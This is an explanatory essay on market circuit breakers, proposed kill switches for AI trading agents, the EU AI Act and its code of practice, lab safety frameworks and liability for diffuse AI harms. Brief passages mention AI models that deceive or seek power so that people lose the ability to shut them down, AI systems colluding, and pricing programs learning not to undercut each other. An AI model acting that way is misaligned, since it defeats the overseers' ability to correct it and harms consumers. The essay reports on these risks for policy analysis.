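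The pre-trade checks come from the SEC's Market Access Rule, which NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* credits with new risk controls at brokers. The SEC fined Knight Capital for inadequate controls after its failure, and the checks are better suited to a failure like that than to the flash crash. The fund in the flash crash sold through many small orders, and a check on each one would probably have found nothing unusual. A limit on how fast the fund could sell, or on how far the price could fall while it sold, would have been more useful.

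### August 2015 and March 2020

The new halts had a difficult test on 24 August 2015. According to the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the market opened. The market-wide halt should have begun at 7 per cent, but it depended on the official index, which never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent. The index was still using the previous Friday's prices for the many shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange.

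Meanwhile, the limits on individual securities stopped trading in many exchange-traded funds, whose units people buy and sell like shares. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 such funds paused at least once. The quarter of funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than the quarter that moved least closely. They suggest that investors who wanted to get out of the whole market quickly were likely to sell funds that moved closely with the index.

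Exchanges also used different procedures to reopen trading after a pause, which added to the confusion, according to ICI, a trade association for investment funds. The SEC approved a more uniform process in 2017 (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). Under it, other exchanges generally had to wait for a share's main exchange to reopen it, and trading could not resume anywhere without price bands.

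Despite these problems, the bands seem to have helped. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017) found that large, short-lived price swings were less common with the bands than before the first single-share pauses. Markets also changed in other ways over those years, so the bands may not account for the whole decline.

The market-wide halt finally worked in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 pushed the S&P 500 down 7 per cent on four days. On 16 March the fall took one second of trading. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The futures exchange took about a minute to stop trading because its staff did it by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. During that minute, traders exchanged some 4,400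 futures and options contracts.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the March 2020 trading halts calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became steadier afterwards, although the index fell further after every halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and trading costs rose just after markets reopened, but that investors also began to buy the hardest-hit shares. These findings don't show how well a halt would work in another flash crash, because investors in March 2020 had a real reason to sell. A pause is probably more useful when the fall is a mistake and buyers only need time to notice.

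### When a halt speeds up the selling

Suppose an investor needs cash today, the market is down 6 per cent, and trading will stop at 7 per cent. Selling now looks safer than waiting, because in a few minutes it may be impossible. If enough investors sell for this reason, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of how circuit breakers affect trading before a halt. In the model, a halt leaves investors stuck with shares they can't sell, whatever news arrives. As a halt gets closer, they want to hold fewer shares, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that trading increased, prices swung more, and sharp falls became more likely as the market approached a trigger. Falling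 markets are often turbulent anyway, so it is hard to know how much the trigger itself contributed.

The clearest failure was in China, which introduced a rule in January 2016 to halt stock trading when the market moved 5 per cent. The rule halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts contributed to the volatility they were supposed to reduce.

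The Working Group found no magnet effect in the United States. It argued that after trading resumed in March 2020, the index settled at levels that had little relation to the 7 or 13 per cent triggers. That is a reason to doubt a pull towards 13 per cent, but it doesn't show whether people sold faster on the way to 7. A study by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, is more relevant because it examined trading just before the halts. It found that traders tended to hold back. Both groups represent exchanges that designed or run such halts, and four halts in ten days is a small sample.

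In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, one of the researchers, favors keeping circuit breakers but recommends wider limits in markets where large moves are normal, and triggers that respond to signs of disorderly trading as well as price. He saw no obvious signs of dysfunction before the March 2020 halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them.

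### A kill switch for AI traders

In the EU and the UK, a firm that trades by algorithm must already be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Breeden said in June 2026 that the Bank of England's work with other central banks could explore whether markets need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A switch for shutting off faulty programs requires someone to identify which programs are faulty. In the flash crash, most programs were doing what they had done all week, so an official might not have found a faulty one before the market recovered. A switch that responds to the state of the market avoids this problem, but it is an ordinary circuit breaker and has the same drawbacks.

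Switching off only the AI traders could make the price fall faster, because they may include most of the remaining buyers. Members of the Bank's advisory group also worried that a kill switch might stop payments as well as the system it was meant to stop, and that agents might act too fast for existing controls. Some members questioned whether AI trading posed any risks that older trading algorithms didn't.

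Breeden also suggested building public goals into the agents themselves. For example, a trading agent could lose points in training for selling heavily when few buyers remain. Its owner would make less money than rivals whose agents had no such penalty, so regulators would probably have to require the penalty for every firm.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes close to naming harm from intended use. Providers of "high-risk" systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its "intended purpose", the use that providers describe in their instructions and advertising. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, take measures against the risks, and use what they learn after the system goes on sale. A similar duty could have led the maker of the American hospital software to find the bias, because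 the maker had the data to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, the duties will leave large gaps. The high-risk list includes safety components for managing road traffic and supplying electricity, but not share trading, and probably not a driver's navigation app. Systems in none of the Act's categories "remain mostly unregulated", according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes and those built solely for scientific research, the two areas where Shah and colleagues think a mistake is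 most likely to cause severe harm.

Each provider also assesses its own system. It may have to consider how that system interacts with others, but it can't easily find out how many people use its rivals' systems or how those systems will respond.

The EU's Digital Services Act includes a duty better suited to side effects. The largest online platforms must assess the risks that their services pose to society, including risks from the ordinary operation of their ranking algorithms. This duty covers the kind of harm that Facebook's ranking caused, and it applies even if nobody misused the service.

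### What developers have agreed to check

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from ordinary use, because the law covers risks that may come from a model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

A code of practice spells out how to comply. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements of the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The code names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this list as a compromise, reached after considerable tension over whether to focus on extreme dangers or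 give other risks equal attention.

Two of the four risks are mainly about misuse, and a third, manipulation, can be. Loss of control is closer to misalignment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition of it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A ministry that no longer knew how to work without its AI system might fit that definition, but most of the causes the code gives as examples are in the model, such as deception or power-seeking.

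The code can still cover harm from intended use. It lists broad categories of risk, such as risks to public safety and to society, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the code's sources of risk include coordination failures and collusion between AI systems. A developer that took this seriously could test what happens when thousands of copies of its model trade or give directions at once. But the risks the code specifically names are much easier for a regulator to check.

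Companies' safety frameworks have been narrower. Shah and colleagues present Google DeepMind's framework as the company's way of dealing with misuse, and later versions also cover misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

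OpenAI also published its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Among other things, the harm had to be measurable, and either immediate or irreparable. A slow loss of human influence might count as irreparable, since it could become permanent, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Under these frameworks, companies test what one model can do, so a company could follow its own framework fully and never look for a gridlock.

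### Who pays for the damage?

People who are harmed can sometimes sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes suing easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

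The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so someone who became seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot might have a claim. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so a pension fund that lost money in a flash crash could not. In most countries, a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

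It is also unclear whether the route finder in the gridlocked city is defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, but the driver only got home a little late, and the person who needed the ambulance may never have used the app.

A claimant could instead argue negligence, which depends on what the company should have foreseen. Courts reached different answers to that question in two cases about the same fire. In 1951, the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. The owners of a damaged wharf lost their case because the court accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships brought a separate case with different evidence and won, because the court found that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small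 risk of fire.

Research can therefore change who is liable. Before anyone had studied what happens when most drivers follow the same advice, a navigation company could reasonably say it did not expect a jam, but that is harder to say now. The European Commission proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

Liability works poorly for catastrophes. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for about 1 per cent of it. The other 99 per cent hardly affects the company's decisions, unless the law makes the company buy insurance or take precautions in advance.

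### Harm from everyone and no one

Even when a defendant clearly owed a duty and can afford to pay damages, a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose 100,000 cars with AI assistants delay an ambulance by 12 minutes, an average of less than a hundredth of a second per car. If five companies supply the assistants, each can argue that the ambulance would have been late even without its customers' cars.

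Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980, California's highest court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy to sue several manufacturers, although the women could not tell which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. But the women claimed that all the manufacturers had sold a dangerous drug, whereas in the gridlock no company's advice would have been dangerous by itself.

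Price collusion raises a similar problem. If the pricing programs at German petrol stations learned not to undercut each other, drivers paid more even though each station had only bought a legal product. Competition law in the EU and the United States mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, or coordination close to an agreement. Firms that monitor each other's prices and respond independently are usually acting lawfully, and this probably remains true if they automate the monitoring with software.

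Antitrust cases are easier to make when competitors give private information to a shared supplier. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data, which it used to recommend rents. But in 2025, a US appeals court ruled that competing Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

A government can regulate firms' conduct directly, without having to prove that they made an agreement. In 2011, Austria began limiting petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while letting them cut prices at any time. Such a rule applies whether a manager or a learning program sets the price, and nobody has to prove intent. It can backfire, because a station that must wait until tomorrow to raise its price again may choose a higher price today.
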